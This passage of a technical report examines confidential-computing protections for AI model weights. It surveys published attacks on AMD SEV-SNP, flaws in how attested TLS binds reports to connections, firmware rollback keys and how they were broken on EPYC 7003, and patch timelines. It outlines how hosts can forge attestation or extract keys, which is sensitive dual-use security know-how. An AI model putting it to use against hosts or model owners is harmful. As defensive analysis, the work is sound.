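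Three related attacks target the secure processor's use of memory in other ways. *RMPocalypse* (2025) corrupts the ownership table during startup on Zen 3, 4 and 5. *BreakFAST* (XCA) redirects the secure processor's writes to registers that control other parts of the chip. In *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), the hypervisor changes a setting so that the secure processor no longer sees the same version of memory as the main processor, which lets the host forge a virtual machine's control data.

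Other attacks target secrets in the processor instead of the table. In Skyfall, the hypervisor makes a virtual machine fail to start and reads what remains in the cache. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key, which is much like a model key, although they had altered the test machine to pause while the key was in the registers. StackWarp changes where a protected program keeps its working data. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that the attack can recover an RSA private key from a single faulty signature. StackWarp needs hyperthreading, which runs two programs on one core, so operators can block it by turning hyperthreading off.

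No one has published an attack like Fabricked on Intel's TDX, and Intel supplies signed software for the parts of startup that AMD leaves to the motherboard. But the lack of a published attack is weaker evidence of TDX's security than it looks. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine Intel too, but gave up because its checks are proprietary and undocumented, whereas AMD had published much of the code that helped them find the flaw. Google reviewed TDX and found no such weakness, but its reviewers complained about the same lack of documentation.

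### Connections that lead to another machine

Even if the attestation report is genuine, a client needs to know that it comes from the machine at the other end of the connection. Attested TLS is meant to establish this. TLS is the standard protocol for encrypted connections, and the attested version adds the report to the handshake in which the two sides agree on their keys. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) tests seven ways of tying the report to the connection, using ProVerif, a program that searches protocols for attacks.

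| Method | What ties the report to the connection | Where it was used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's random number from the handshake | – |
| 2 | A random number sent for attestation | – |
| 3 | A value derived from the handshake's secrets | – |
| 4 | The server's public key | – |
| 5 | 2 and 3 together | – |
| 6 | 2 and 4 together | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Meta's AI, an industry group's shared code |
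| 7 | 2, 3 and 4 together | A draft internet standard |

None of the seven ensures that the report is tied to the keys that encrypt the client's data. If only a random number links them, an attacker in the middle can forward that number to a genuine machine and pass off the resulting report as their own. If the report also contains the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key. Sardar (2026) notes that an attacker could get it if a flaw in the code leaks it or if somebody outside the TEE had it from the start. For Cocos AI, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, extracting the key takes physical access or an advanced attack on the processor.

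SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* lists Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp among the affected systems. Sardar says in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that an extensive outside review of Meta's system missed the problem. By September 2026, the industry group had archived its code, and another vendor, Privasys, had moved to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable.

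They also compare severity scores, 7.5 out of 10 for the attested TLS flaw and 5.9 for Fabricked, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are a poor guide here because AMD's rating is lower when an attack needs administrator privileges, and in confidential computing the administrator is the attacker.

Diverting connections threatens users' data more than it threatens model keys. A user's prompts normally go to a service on machines the attacker can't reach. With a leaked connection key, an attacker can impersonate that service and collect prompts on their own machine. Sakurai argues that diversion matters only if it leads to a machine where physical attacks are feasible. A thief who hosts a model already has such a machine, so diversion gains them little.

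The key broker's use of a transport key resembles method 6 in the table, but *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* points out that an attacker gains nothing by merely relaying the encrypted traffic. To read the model key in transit, the attacker would have to extract the private transport key from protected memory, and anyone who could do that could probably take the model key from the same memory after it arrived.

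The exception is a broker that sends the model key over an ordinary attested TLS connection when the host also holds the private key for that connection, for example because the host's software installed it. The host could then obtain the model key without attacking the TEE. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) recommends attesting the machine before giving it any secrets. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells this arrangement, but the advice is sound provided the machine makes its own private key. Sardar and colleagues want attestation to follow the handshake, and are still analysing their own protocol for this.

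### Refusing old firmware

An AMD update can permanently fix a particular vulnerability, unlike Google's updates to Widevine's software version. The developer can also check that the host has installed the update, because the attestation report includes the firmware version. For Fabricked, AMD published the minimum version that a verifier should accept for each processor series.

A host could try to run old, vulnerable firmware and report a newer version. AMD prevents this by giving each version a different signing key. In simplified form, the chip starts from a secret number $s_{255}$ and applies a hash function $H$ repeatedly:

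$$s_{v-1} = H(s_v).$$

Firmware version $v$ receives $s_v$ and uses it to derive its signing key. The minimum version for the EPYC 7003 series after Fabricked is 29. Version 28 receives $s_{28}$, from which it can calculate $s_{27}$ but not $s_{29}$, because nobody can run the hash backwards. A host can therefore use Fabricked on version 28 to forge a measurement, but the report will carry version 28's signature, so the broker will refuse it.

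This protection has failed on the EPYC 7003 series. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes how an attacker can load their own code onto the secure processor through a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021, then exploit missing write protection on the chip's fuses to extract the starting secret. With $s_{255}$, the attacker can calculate the key for any version, including future versions. The attack needs only software access, and its code is public. A cautious developer would now refuse that series, whatever version it reports.

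On newer processors, a broker that requires regular renewal can also raise the minimum version for models already in use. An honest hospital would then lose its model until its server maker supplied the update, and the change would not stop a dishonest hospital from using weights it had already copied.

### How long hosts stayed exposed

The Fabricked fix came in the same package as the BreakFAST fix for the 7003 series. Thomas-Krenn's *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), which lists the BreakFAST fix, dates the package to 15 December, while AMD's bulletin dates it to 2 December.

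| Attack | Reported to AMD | Fix for server processors | Made public | From report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | 3 August 2025 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | 14 April 2026 | 115–134 days |
| BreakFAST | 26 September 2025 | December 2025 (7003 series, one flaw) | 12 May 2026 | 67–80 days |
| StackWarp | Not stated | July and October 2025 | January 2026 | – |
| Mior | Not stated | 12 August 2026, with platform firmware due in December | November 2026 | – |

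The intervals are minimums because the flaws existed before anyone reported them, and after AMD releases a fix, the server maker has to build it into an update and the host has to install it.

The developer's firmware policy also affects how long the weights are exposed. A broker that always required the newest firmware would have blocked Fabricked as soon as the update reached its hosts. If the required version was updated only after AMD's bulletin, the weights would have stayed exposed for 254 days after the report. Schlüter and colleagues note that under such embargoes, cloud providers have to be told about a flaw before their customers so that they can install the fix, even though the providers may be the attackers in this threat model.

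Even the strictest policy would not have been enough, because Mior worked on firmware from before and after the Fabricked fix. A Zen 5 server with every available update was therefore vulnerable to at least one of these attacks until 12 August 2026, more than a year after the Fabricked report. If fixing Mior also requires the platform firmware update, the server remained vulnerable into December. A developer who released weights to such a server during that time cannot tell from its attestation reports whether the host copied them.
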